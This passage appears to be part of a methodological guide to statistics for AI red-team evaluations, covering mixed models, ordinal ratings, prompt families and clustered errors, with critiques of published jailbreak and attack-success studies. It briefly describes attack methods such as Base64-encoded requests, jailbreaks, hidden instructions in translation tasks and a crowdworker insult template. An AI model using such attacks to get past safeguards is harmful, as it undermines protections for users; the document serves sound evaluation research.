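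| Model | Requests | Opinion piece | Instructions | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional logit | 20 or 1,000 | 20.0% | 30.0% | +10.0 |
| Squeezed beta, one precision | 20 | 28.8% | 26.3% | −2.5 |
| Squeezed beta, one precision | 1,000 | 29.1% | 17.8% | −11.3 |
| Squeezed beta, a precision for each type | 20 | 21.4% | 31.1% | +9.6 |
| Squeezed beta, a precision for each type | 1,000 | 19.0% | 24.8% | +5.8 |
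| Zero-inflated beta, a precision for each type | 20 or 1,000 | 20.2% | 30.0% | +9.9 |

(Differences are calculated before rounding.)

With one precision for all requests, the type with the lower average logit must get the lower mean. Instructions have six zeros, so their average logit is −1.75, against −1.51 for opinion pieces. With 1,000 requests, the averages are −4.1 and −2.0, because each zero has a more negative logit. The second equation, which lets precision differ by type, restores the correct sign of the difference. The estimated precision is 8.9 for opinion pieces and 1.3 for instructions, so the model can fit the zeros with wide scatter instead of a low mean. Even then, the estimated difference depends on the sample size.

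The zero-inflated model comes close to the observed means and separates two effects of instructions. Instructions raise the probability of a zero from 10% to 60% and the average of the other scores from 22% to 75%. Ordered beta regression would be a poor choice for these data because its single coefficient for instructions cannot make zeros more common and the remaining scores higher at the same time.

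These results don't settle which type is worse in general, because the corrected standard error of the 10-point difference is about 13 points with 20 requests. With 1,000 requests it would be 1.8 points, and the squeezed model with one precision parameter would give a wrong answer with little apparent uncertainty.

### Ratings from 1 to 5

Many judges can give only a few grades. The judge that Angell and colleagues used has five, and a beta distribution describes five separate values poorly. Averaging the grades assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but there is no reason to think so on a scale that runs from refusal to complete instructions.

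Ordinal regression uses only the order of the grades. The most common version, the proportional-odds model, is

logit(P(y ≥ c)) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … − τ_c

for c = 2, 3, 4 and 5. There are four thresholds τ but only one coefficient for each feature. The odds ratio e^β₁ applies equally to scoring at least 2, at least 3 and so on.

Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, fitted this model to grades of incorrect, partially correct or correct for 25 programming questions, which three language models each answered three times. A random effect for each question accounted for differences in difficulty. The odds ratio for Claude 4 Sonnet against GPT 4.1 was 1.73, with a 95% interval from 0.92 to 3.26. The change in percentage points depends on the starting probability, so this ratio would raise a 10% chance of reaching a given grade to 16%, and a 50% chance to 63%.

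An analyst can check the assumption of one odds ratio by splitting the scale at several points and calculating the ratio at each. The assumption fails for the invented scores. Scores above 0 go to 40% of instructions and 90% of opinion pieces, so the odds ratio of instructions to opinion pieces is 0.07. For scores of 0.5 or more, the ratio is 6. A single coefficient would average these opposite effects, so the analyst should report the separate ratios or let the coefficient vary with the threshold.

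Many analysts use a rank test instead. The Mann-Whitney test is based on how often a random response from one group scores higher than a random response from the other, counting ties as half. If group membership is the only feature, it tests almost the same hypothesis as the proportional-odds model. However, the p-value does not measure the size of the effect, and the test cannot include other features. It can also favor the group with the lower mean. In the invented data, a random instruction request outscores a random opinion request only 43% of the time, although instruction requests have the higher mean. With 1,000 requests, the rank test and a test of the means would both be highly significant, in opposite directions.

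Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) used this test in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success*. They sent the 520 AdvBench requests to seven open models and switched three elements on and off: a system prompt asking for caution, an instruction about how to begin the answer, and a jailbreak. A judge rated every response from 1 to 5, and they counted 3 or more as a successful attack. With requests encoded in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, the cautious system prompt lowered Llama 2's success rate from 31% to 22% (p = 0.01).

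Their tables show two success rates beside one p-value, but the p-value is computed from all five grades, while the success rates count only scores of at least 3. The p-value can therefore differ from one computed on the success rates. In one comparison for a Mistral model, removing the instruction about how to begin lowered the success rate from 8.3% to below 1%, with a reported p-value of 0.007. A direct test of 43 successes against at most three would give a p-value below one in a hundred million. Scores of 2 may have become more common as higher scores disappeared, which would partly offset the drop in a rank-based test, but readers can't check this without the counts for each grade.

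The test also treats the two sets of responses as independent, although both come from the same 520 requests. Ignoring the pairing usually makes p-values too large, because the differences between requests stay in the comparison. Machado and colleagues used a paired test, McNemar's, when they repeated the analysis with a second judge that gives only safe or unsafe verdicts. McNemar's test counts the requests whose verdict changed in each direction. Some significance labels in those results are unreliable, since one comparison with p = 0.07 is marked significant and one with p = 0.01 is marked not significant.

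The middle grades also have little support. Three people checked the first judge on 52 responses and agreed with it closely, but the comparison covered only whether each response was safe or unsafe. It does not show that people would recognise a difference between a 2 and a 3, which the success rates depend on. With reliable grades, an ordinal model with a random effect for each request, like the one Kuhn and Couch fitted for their questions, would use the pairing and estimate the size of each effect.

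## Multilevel models with prompts, topics, raters and models

Kuhn and Couch's random effect covers only variation between questions, but a red-team test usually has several sources of variation. Prompts fall into topics, more than one person may rate the responses, and evaluators often send the same prompts to several models. A multilevel model, also known as a mixed model, gives each source its own term in a single regression.

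### Building the model term by term

The normal-deviation model for counts is already a simple multilevel model. For a single verdict y, it reads

logit(P(y = 1)) = β₀ + β₁x + u

The coefficients β₀ and β₁ are fixed effects, which have one value for the whole dataset. The prompt's normally distributed deviation u (ε in the count model), with standard deviation σ, is a random effect. It is a random intercept because it moves the prompt's starting level up or down. In the invented test, with no features, maximum likelihood gives β₀ of about −3.6 and σ of about 2.9. According to this fit, 95% of prompts have harm rates between 0.01% and 89%.

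Topics, raters and tested models can join the same sum:

logit(P(y = 1)) = β₀ + β₁x + t + u + r + m

Each prompt belongs to one topic, so prompts are nested within topics. Raters and models are crossed with prompts, because every model can answer every prompt and every rater can judge the responses.

The analyst has to decide which of these effects are random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items and prompt wordings as random, because the conclusions should hold for others that might have been drawn, and models as fixed, because evaluators choose them deliberately. The decision also depends on the number of levels, since three or four topics give very little information about how much topics vary in general.

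With random intercepts alone, a feature shifts the logit by the same β₁ for every topic and prompt. A random slope lets the shift vary by replacing β₁x with (β₁ + s)x, where s differs between topics or prompts. A jailbreak might then raise the logit by 2 on average, but by 0 in one topic and by 4 in another. If x indicates which of two models answered, a random slope for each prompt lets the gap between the models differ from prompt to prompt, which is a prompt-by-model interaction.

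*TRIAGE* (2024), a test of language models on questions about mass casualty events, has such slopes. Its formula, in the notation of the R package lme4, is

correct_answer ~ model * prompt_type + (1 + model | question_id) + (1 | syntax)

The terms before each bar vary across the groups named after it. Each question has its own difficulty and its own gaps between models, and each syntax version has its own intercept.

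| Variance of | A large value means that | To reduce its share of the error, add |
|---|---|---|
| Topic effects | whole subjects are more dangerous than others | topics |
| Prompt effects | prompts within a topic differ | prompts |
| Rater effects | some raters call more responses harmful | raters |
| Model effects | the tested models differ in overall safety | models, if the aim is to generalise to others |
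| Prompt-by-model effects | models fail on different prompts | prompts |

### Typical rates and average rates

The coefficients of a mixed model are easy to misread because they describe harm rates conditional on the prompt effect u, which can differ from the average rate over all prompts. Suppose that β₀ is −4 and the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the logit scale. A typical prompt, with u = 0, has a harm rate of 1/(1 + e⁴) = 1.8%. The average harm rate over all prompts is the mean of 1/(1 + e^(4 − 2z)) over a standard normal z, which is 6.8% by numerical integration.

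The average harm rate is higher than the typical prompt's because the logit curve is lopsided near zero. A prompt two standard deviations above the typical one has a harm rate of 50%, while a prompt two below has 0.03%, so dangerous prompts raise the average far more than safe ones lower it. Only about a quarter of the prompts have harm rates above the average. Converting the intercept to a percentage and reporting it as the harm rate would understate the average almost fourfold. In the fit to the invented test, the typical rate is 2.7% and the average is 14%, close to the observed 15%.

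Averaging also pulls odds ratios toward 1, as it did in Harrison's simulations. If a jailbreak raises the logit by 1, the odds of harm rise 2.7-fold for any single prompt, but the average rate goes from 6.8% to 13.0%, which only doubles the odds. The averaged odds ratio depends on how much the prompts differ, so two studies of the same jailbreak on different prompt sets can report different averaged odds ratios even if it has the same effect on every prompt.

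Switching methods within an analysis can therefore change what the estimates mean. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, fitted logistic mixed models to yes-or-no features of participants' written answers, with fallbacks that included generalised estimating equations and logistic regression with clustered standard errors. These two fallbacks estimate effects averaged over participants, which tend to be closer to zero than the effects in a mixed model. Converting all the results to average rates can make them comparable.

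### Splitting the variation

A logistic model is equivalent to one in which each response has an unobserved tendency towards harm, and the judge rules it harmful when the tendency is above zero. The random part of that tendency within a prompt follows a logistic distribution, which has a variance of π²/3, or 3.29. The share of variation due to prompts is then

σ² / (σ² + 3.29)

or 55% for a standard deviation of 2. Topic, rater and model variances go into the denominator as well, and each has its own share.

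This 55% is a share of the variance in the hidden tendency. In the same example, differences between prompts account for only 25% of the variance in the actual verdicts, because most verdicts are 0. The beta-binomial model's intraclass correlation is on the scale of verdicts, so it is not comparable with a percentage for the hidden tendency. For the invented test, the mixed model gives 72%, while the beta-binomial fit gave 44% from the same counts.

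A linear model avoids this problem but assumes a straight-line relationship. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) fitted one to right and wrong answers from systems reached through an API or a chat window. The variance was 0.040 between test items, 0.026 between benchmarks and 0.004 between systems. These correspond to standard deviations of 20, 16 and 6 percentage points, so the choice of item mattered much more than the choice of system. The model let the gap between the API and the chat window vary by benchmark but not by item, because each item had only an intercept. The analysis also resampled whole items as a check.

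### Partial pooling and topics with no harmful response

When topics are random effects, the model pulls each topic's estimate towards the overall mean. On the logit scale, the weight on the topic's own data is roughly

τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the standard deviation between topics and SE is the standard error of the topic's own logit. Suppose the overall rate is 5%, τ is 1, and two topics both have an observed rate of 20%. The topic with 2 harmful responses in 10 attempts, each on a different prompt, has a weight of 62% and an estimated rate of 12%. The topic with 40 in 200 has a weight of 97% and an estimate of 19%.

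Partial pooling matters most for a topic with no harmful responses. If the topic is a fixed effect, the maximum likelihood estimate of its coefficient is minus infinity, a problem called separation. Software then reports a large negative estimate with an enormous standard error, so the usual Wald test, which is based on their ratio, is not significant however many refusals there were. The same happens when a tested model never gives a harmful response.

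A prior keeps the estimate finite, but the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. Suppose 100 attempts on a topic, each using a different prompt, produce no harmful responses, and the rate for topics in general is known to be 5%.

| Standard deviation between topics | Estimated rate (posterior median) | Upper end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 3% |
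| 5 | 0.04% | 1.5% |

Given the same 100 refusals, the median varies more than a hundredfold but the upper end only fourfold, so the upper end is the figure to report for such topics. The estimate of how much topics differ comes from the data when there are many topics and from the analyst's prior on τ when there are few.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), which tested whether explanations written by language models help people judge AI decisions, used priors that are common in practice. The fixed effects have a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1.5, which makes an odds ratio above 20 unlikely before seeing the data. The standard deviation of the random intercepts has a broad half-t prior, which favours small values but allows large ones. If a topic has no observed harmful responses, the analyst should refit the model with a wider and a narrower prior and report how much the estimate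 changes.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose a second model, B, answers the ten prompts of the invented test, again 20 times each.

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 17 | 30 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| B minus A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −7 | −9 | −14 |

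Model B's rate is 8%, down 7 points from 15%. The paired analysis uses the ten per-prompt differences as its data. Their standard deviation is 18 points, and dividing by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 5.8 points. Treating the two sets of ten shares as unrelated would give a standard error of 9.8 points, because difficulty that affects both models on prompts such as number 10 would count as noise.

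The variance of the differences is 0.033. Chance within the 20 attempts accounts for 0.006 of this, and the prompt-by-model interaction accounts for the remaining 0.027, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 17 points. Model B is much safer on prompts 9 and 10, and possibly more dangerous on prompts 5 and 8.

A mixed model with a random intercept for each prompt, but no random slope, assumes that this second part is zero, so it treats the gap between the models as the same on every prompt and includes only the chance variation.

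| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent attempts per model | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Two unrelated sets of ten prompts | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| Paired differences, or random slopes | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| Random intercepts only | 2.5 | 2.8 |

(The figures for the two mixed models come from linear versions, so that they are in percentage points.)

Model B would appear clearly safer under the intercept-only model, but the paired analysis shows that ten prompts are too few to tell which model is safer on prompts in general. More attempts would not help much, since the standard error would still be 5.2 points even with unlimited attempts on these prompts. The smaller standard error of 2.5 points is correct only for conclusions about these ten prompts.

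With one attempt per prompt and model, omitting the interaction between prompt and model matters little, because it can't be separated from the chance variation, which already includes it. When attempts are repeated, omitting it makes the intervals too narrow, and the error grows with each repetition.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* may contain a real example. It compared the correctness of comments from the best human reviewer and GPT-5.2. A paired comparison gave p = 0.046, while a mixed model of the individual comments, with a random intercept for each paper, gave p < 0.001. The study attributes the difference to the mixed model's greater power. But the model has no term for reviewers doing better on some papers than on others, and omitting it would also lower the p-value.

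When many models are tested, allowing slopes to vary by prompt leads to an item response model. If prompts share a template, the analysis also needs an effect for each template family or standard errors clustered by family.

### NIST AI 800-3

The fullest official guidance on these models is the NIST report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report applies generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs), the wider class that includes the logistic mixed model, to simulated data and to the results of 22 language models on three question-answering benchmarks, not to red-team prompts.

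For generalized accuracy, the GLMMs gave estimates close to the plain averages, with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals were widest for the plain average, narrower for an average over repeated trials, and narrowest for the GLMM. NIST notes that this extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the data and holds when the model is well specified. Harm rates that are concentrated at 0 and 1 can violate those assumptions, as in Harrison's simulations.

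The report also uses the multilevel models to describe the test itself. The tested language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task asks about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each argument question, but the table questions differed more in difficulty. In a red-team test, the same contrast would separate a topic where a few prompts nearly always draw harmful responses from one where any prompt occasionally does. ASR@N would rise much further in the second topic as N grows.

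The estimated question difficulties can also expose faults in a test. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned. NIST advises evaluators to use an explicit statistical model, disclose its assumptions, and say which kind of accuracy they are estimating.

### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a Bayesian version of the same approach with software. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, build each level of the hierarchy from the level above:

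model effect = overall mean + deviation

domain effect = model effect + deviation

subdomain effect = domain effect + deviation

The subdomain effect is the logit of the success rate. Each set of deviations has its own standard deviation, so data from one subdomain inform the estimates for others.

Their first example estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's performance at 47% on 1,257 coding items (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on 6,768 reasoning items (83% to 85%). The overall estimate lies midway between the two, while a plain average over items would be 78% because there are more reasoning items. They count this in the statistical model's favour, but the choice between the two overall figures depends on whether the population of interest weights domains or items equally.

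They also say that conventional error bars are too narrow and that the hierarchical model's wider intervals show the benefit of pooling, but the plots compare a single standard error with a 95% interval, which is about four standard errors wide from end to end. For the coding items, the ordinary 95% interval is 44% to 50%, almost exactly the same as the hierarchical one. The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning tests. On DS-1000, a coding test of 1,000 items, the hierarchical interval for the weaker result is 34% to 40%. The ordinary formula gives the same interval, because pooling changes very little with samples this large.

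Pooling would change the estimates for small red-team topics a great deal, and the priors in the first two examples are a poor starting point for those topics. They give the standard deviation between domains or subdomains a scale of 0.1 on the logit scale, under which a difference between 50% and 55% is fairly large. Thousands of items can outweigh such a prior, but 100 refusals in a topic might not. The likely result is an estimate of nearly 5% for a topic with no observed harm, as in the table of silent topics above.

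HiBayES also proposes treating two models as performing equally well if the narrower of their intervals lies wholly inside the wider. This is unsafe with little data. If two models each refuse a prompt 20 times out of 20, their intervals are identical, although one might have a harm rate of 10% and the other 0.001%. A better test is to fix in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then check whether the interval for the difference between the models lies within that limit in both directions.

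The third example is closer to red teaming because success was nearly all or nothing. Four models attempted 165 tasks from the GAIA benchmark, with 10 repeats per task and setting, for 11,650 observations. The regression had effects for the model, the difficulty level, the task, and the amount of reasoning the model was allowed. The beta-binomial version scored better than the binomial version on WAIC, which rewards accurate prediction and penalises flexibility. The beta-binomial version gives each combination of task, model and reasoning setting its own success probability, so it captures some of the variation that a random slope for each task would capture. More reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty, and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

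Luettgau and colleagues also take the WAIC ranking as evidence that reasoning effort matters, because the beta-binomial model with reasoning ranked above a model without it. But the model without reasoning was binomial, so the two models differ in their distribution as well as in whether they include reasoning. The estimated effects of reasoning are better evidence.

### Instructions to red-teamers: 20,812 attacks

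Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, used a mixed model to ask whether the wording of a red-teamer's instructions affects the attack success rate. They rewrote five real instruction templates for three risk domains and three levels of detail about the risk, which gave 45 instruction texts. A language model acting as the attacker wrote 100 attacks from each text and sent them to five target models. After failed responses dropped out, 20,812 of 22,500 attacks remained. A language-model judge scored each response out of 10, and 6 or more counted as a success. The formula was

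logit(P(success)) = β₀ + level of detail + examples + harm definition + length + domain effect + template effect + target effect

The last three terms are random intercepts, and the four instruction properties before them are fixed effects. All four properties were statistically significant. The success rate was 21.7% when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. It was 15.1% with a definition of harm and 18.7% without one. Short, medium and long instructions had rates of 18.0%, 14.9% and 19.2%. After adjustment for the other terms, short instructions did better than long ones, the reverse of the raw order.

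| Random effect | Variance | Standard deviation | Odds ratio for one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 0.074 | 0.273 | 1.31 |
| Risk domain | 0.046 | 0.214 | 1.24 |
| Instruction template | 0.021 | 0.144 | 1.16 |

An odds ratio of 1.31 would raise a success rate of 17% to 21%. The fixed effects explain 6.2% of the variation on the latent scale, and the fixed and random effects together explain 10.1%. The rest is the logistic residual, which here also includes any differences between attack prompts.

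The formula has no term for the 45 instruction texts, although instruction length and level of detail are properties of those texts. Each text supplies about 460 rows, which the model treats as independent evidence about length. If the texts differed only as much as the target models do, the standard error for comparing short with medium instructions would be about 2.4 times as large. That difference would still be statistically significant, since its z-value is 12, but the advantage of long over medium instructions, with a z-value of 2.6, probably would not be.

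The model also lacks random slopes, which are needed because the effect of detail differed between risk domains. The headline result is that success was higher at low and high levels of detail than at the middle level, but only psychological harm showed this pattern (20.7% at low, 16.0% at middle and 22.7% at high). In the other two domains, success fell as detail increased. An interaction between detail and domain would have shown this difference in the model as well as in the descriptive rates.

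The effects of examples and definitions rest on only five templates, because both properties are constant within a template. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that these effects may partly reflect the templates themselves. Their two tests of the examples effect also disagree, with a likelihood ratio statistic of 11.3 and a squared z-value of 46, which should be about equal for a yes-or-no property. The larger value may not account for uncertainty about the templates. The main patterns recurred when a stronger model wrote the attacks, but that test used the same five templates.

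### Ratings from 18 people

Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, had human raters, so their models include a rater effect. They gave 363 adversarial scenarios to four models, with and without an image, in English and in Mexican Spanish. Nine raters per language scored every response from 1 to 5, for 52,272 ratings of 5,808 responses. The ordinal model was

harm_rating ~ model × modality × language + age + gender + (1 | prompt) + (1 | rater)

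A second, logistic model counted any rating above 1 as a successful attack and added the attack technique, how it was carried out and the category of harm. Both models used weakly informative priors, normal with a standard deviation of 2 for the fixed effects and exponential with a mean of 1 for the standard deviations of the random effects.

The prompt standard deviation was 1.80 for the ratings and 1.74 for attack success. In the attack success model, the standard deviation across the four tested models was about 1.0, so prompt variance was about three times model variance. Ford and colleagues conclude that a headline success rate depends heavily on which prompts a benchmark contains, and they recommend statistical models with prompt effects as the standard.

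Their results show how much conditional and average odds ratios can differ. For attack success, the model's conditional odds ratio for Pixtral Large relative to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 11.6. The raw rates of 41.2% and 11.3% give an odds ratio of 5.5. Dividing the logarithm of 11.6 by √(1 + 0.346 × 1.74²), the flattening factor for averages over prompts, and exponentiating the result also gives 5.5. Both odds ratios are correct, but only the smaller one describes the total number of successful attacks.

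The rater effect matters most for comparisons between languages, because each language had its own raters. The odds of a higher harm rating for Pixtral Large were 0.39 times as high in Spanish as in English, with an interval of 0.24 to 0.61. If raters cause nearly all of the uncertainty in this ratio, the standard deviation between raters is roughly 0.5. The rater effect allows for chance differences between the two panels, but no model could separate the effect of language from a tendency of one whole panel to be more lenient.

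Neither formula includes an effect for the individual response, although nine people rated each response. The formulas also have no random slopes, so the gap between two tested models is the same for every scenario once modality and language are fixed. For the harm ratings of Pixtral Large against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds ratio is 9.6 with limits of 9.0 and 10.4, and this interval is therefore probably too narrow. If the nine raters always agreed, they would provide only as much evidence as one, and the limits would be about 7.7 and 11.9, which would still show a large difference between the two models. GPT-5's odds ratio against Claude is 1.30, with limits of 1.20 and 1.40. Under the same assumption, its lower limit would be about 1.03, and variation in the gap across scenarios could easily push it below 1.

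## Dependence between similar prompts

A mixed model with an intercept for each prompt treats the prompts as independent draws, and so does the usual standard error of a mean harm rate. But red-team prompts often come in families that share a template, a seed request or an author. If one prompt in a family has a high harm rate, the others probably do too, so another prompt from the same family provides less new evidence than an unrelated one.

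### How prompt families arise

Evaluators create families of similar prompts when they need many prompts quickly. Kanke combined claims with 15 templates, and the choice of template explained nearly all the differences between GPT-5.5's prompts. Angell and colleagues rephrased each of their requests 25 times. Feffer and colleagues had a language model write 100 attacks from each set of instructions, and models tend to repeat themselves when they answer the same instructions that many times.

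Prompts written by the same person can also form a family. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large collection of 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers, whom the AI company Anthropic paid to make chat models say harmful things. About 15% of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and changed only X and Y. The notes published with the dataset describe many of these attacks as redundant.

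Ganguli and colleagues checked whether differences between workers had distorted their comparison of models. They fitted a mixed model with a random intercept for each worker, and the main results held. Such distortion was already fairly unlikely because they had assigned workers to models at random. However, differences between workers can still distort an average success rate over all 38,961 attacks.

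### The design effect

Suppose a test has F families of m prompts, with one attempt per prompt. Each verdict has variance σ². Verdicts on two prompts of the same family have correlation ρ, and verdicts from different families are independent. The sum of a family's m verdicts contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, so

variance of a family's mean = [mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = (σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

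Averaging over F independent families divides this by F. With n = Fm prompts in total,

variance of the overall mean = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the prompts were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The other factor, the design effect, has the same form as the factor for repeated attempts on one prompt. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would be equally informative. For 200 prompts in 20 families of ten, with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the data are equivalent to about 54 independent prompts. If 15% of responses are harmful, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if the prompts were independent.

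| Families | Prompts per family | Design effect (ρ = 0.3) | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 200 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.3 | 154 |
| 40 | 5 | 2.2 | 91 |
| 20 | 10 | 3.7 | 54 |
| 4 | 50 | 15.7 | 13 |

Writing more prompts for existing families soon adds little information. Twenty families with ρ = 0.3 can never provide more information than about 67 independent prompts (20/0.3), however many variants the evaluator writes.

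When families differ in size, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared family sizes divided by n, which is the size of the family that an average prompt belongs to. Suppose that 50 of the crowdworkers made 80% of the attacks and the other 274 made the rest, with equal shares within each group. The average attack then comes from a worker who made about 500. Even a correlation of 0.01 between attacks by the same worker would give a design effect of 6 and make the 38,961 attacks equivalent to about 6,500 independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 would reduce that to about 1,500.

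### Clustered standard errors and the family bootstrap

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences, for language model evaluations. The analyst doesn't have to know ρ. For outcomes y with mean ȳ, the formula is equivalent to

SE = (1/n) × √[ sum over families of (sum of y − ȳ within the family)² ]

Deviations within a family are summed, and the sum is then squared. If they mostly have the same sign, the total is large and so is the standard error. If they are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

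In the invented ten-prompt test, suppose that prompts 9 and 10 share a template and the other eight are unrelated. The observed shares of prompts 9 and 10 are 25 and 70 points above the mean, so the formula adds them into a single deviation of 95 points. The standard error rises from 8.7 to 10.8 points, including a small correction for having only nine families. To compare two models, Miller applies the formula to the per-prompt differences between their scores. Grouping prompts 9 and 10 raises the standard error of the difference between models A and B from 5.8 to 7.6 points.

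Miller also calculated both kinds of standard error for real results on three question-answering tests.

| Test | Questions | Groups | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about shared passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 0.54 |
| RACE-H (questions about shared passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| MGSM (maths questions in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.28 |

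The last column gives ρ, calculated from the design effect as if all groups in a test were the same size, so the DROP figure in particular may be too high. Translations of one maths question are about as alike as the prompts in the 200-prompt example, but red-team families could be much more or much less alike. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for such calculations, cites Miller's threefold increase as an effect of sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller's figure describes different questions about the same passage.

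The bootstrap can also account for this dependence in quantities without a simple formula, such as ASR@N. The analyst draws whole families with replacement, keeps every prompt and attempt in each family drawn, and recalculates the quantity each time. Drawing single prompts would break up the families and give an interval that is too narrow. But with only a few families, the results can be erratic. In the invented test with nine families, 35% of the resamples would leave out the family of prompts 9 and 10, and the mean harm rate in those resamples would be about 3%.

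Some prompts belong to two families. Each of Kanke's prompts has a claim and a template, and clustering by claim alone would miss nearly all the dependence. The analyst can cluster by both properties, or by only one if the other has little effect.

### Estimating equations and random family effects

To relate harm to prompt features, an analyst needs a regression that accounts for correlation within families. Generalised estimating equations use the same formula for the mean as logistic regression and assume a correlation within families, usually a single ρ for every pair of prompts in a family. This assumption determines how much weight each family gets. The standard errors are calculated from the observed deviations, as in Miller's formula, and remain valid in large samples even if the assumed correlation is wrong. The coefficients describe average rates, unlike those of a mixed model.

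The weights can change the estimate considerably. Suppose 200 prompts form one family of 105 and 19 families of five. In a plain average, the large family has 52.5% of the weight. With a single ρ of 0.3, estimating equations give each family a weight proportional to m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), and the large family's share falls to 7%. The two averages estimate different quantities, especially if family size is related to harm. Attackers may write more variants of a template that works, and the plain average would then exceed the average over templates.

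A random effect for each family extends the mixed model:

logit(θ) = β₀ + β₁x + f + u

Here f is the family's deviation and u is the prompt's own. Unlike the other methods, this model estimates how much families differ and can predict the harm rate of a prompt from a new family. It also partially pools the estimates for small families. But it assumes that family effects follow a normal distribution on the logit scale, which fits poorly if most templates never work and a few nearly always do.

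### Few or unequal families

All of these methods estimate the variation between families from the families in the test, so they need many families. With five families of equal size, a 95% interval based on Miller's formula and the normal distribution would contain the true mean only about 85% of the time, even if the family averages were normally distributed. The usual correction multiplies the variance by F/(F − 1) and replaces the normal distribution with a t-distribution with F − 1 degrees of freedom. With five families, the interval then extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

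That correction still assumes that the family averages are roughly normal. If one template in 20 defeats the model, a test with five templates has a 77% chance of including no such template. The observed variation between families would then be close to zero, and the interval would be too narrow. A random effect doesn't solve this problem, because with few families the estimated variance between them can be zero by chance or depend mainly on the prior.

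Unequal family sizes reduce the effective sample size further. In the example with one family of 105 prompts, the design effect at ρ = 0.3 is about 18, so the 200 prompts carry only about as much information as 11 independent ones, compared with 54 when the 20 families are equal in size. Clustered standard errors tend to miss part of this loss because the big family largely determines the overall mean, so the difference between that family's mean and the overall mean looks small. An evaluator can avoid the problem by limiting the number of prompts per template before the test. Miller also advises analysts who estimate variances from a subsample to draw whole groups.

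### Inferring families from the text

Evaluators often have a list of prompts but no record of how they were written. They then have to infer which prompts belong to the same family, both to compute standard errors and to keep related prompts together when they test a predictor. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

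Llewellyn, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Practical LLM Security Evaluations via Bayesian Modelling*, build the inference into the estimate of the attack success rate. For n prompts, the number of clusters S is unknown and has the prior

S = min(n, B + 1), where B follows a binomial distribution with 50n trials and probability 0.01

For any S, an algorithm repeatedly merges the most similar embeddings until S clusters remain. All prompts in a cluster share one success probability p, which has a uniform prior, so the number of successes on each prompt is binomial. The target is the unweighted average of p over the clusters.

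The fitting procedure draws many values of S from the prior. For each value, it forms the clusters, draws each cluster's p from its beta posterior, and weights the draw by the probability of the observed counts under that clustering. The embeddings therefore determine which prompts are grouped together, and the counts help determine the number of clusters.

The prior on S is centred on about half the number of prompts, although Llewellyn and colleagues call it "relatively diffuse". For 64 prompts, its mean is 33 clusters, and 95% of its probability lies between about 22 and 44. If the 64 prompts came from five templates, the procedure would practically never try five clusters. An analyst who suspects that the prompts come from a few large families should change this prior.

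Llewellyn and colleagues tested the statistical model on four attacks from Garak, an open-source vulnerability scanner. One attack uses 64 prompts that ask for JavaScript code to see whether the language model invents software packages. Another 64 prompts hide an instruction in a translation task, 58 ask for control codes that can disrupt a terminal, and 36 ask the language model to repeat a word forever to see whether it starts producing other text. They chose attacks that sometimes succeeded, so the tests give little evidence of how the statistical model handles prompt sets with no harmful responses. Clustering the prompts changed the estimates and often narrowed the intervals.

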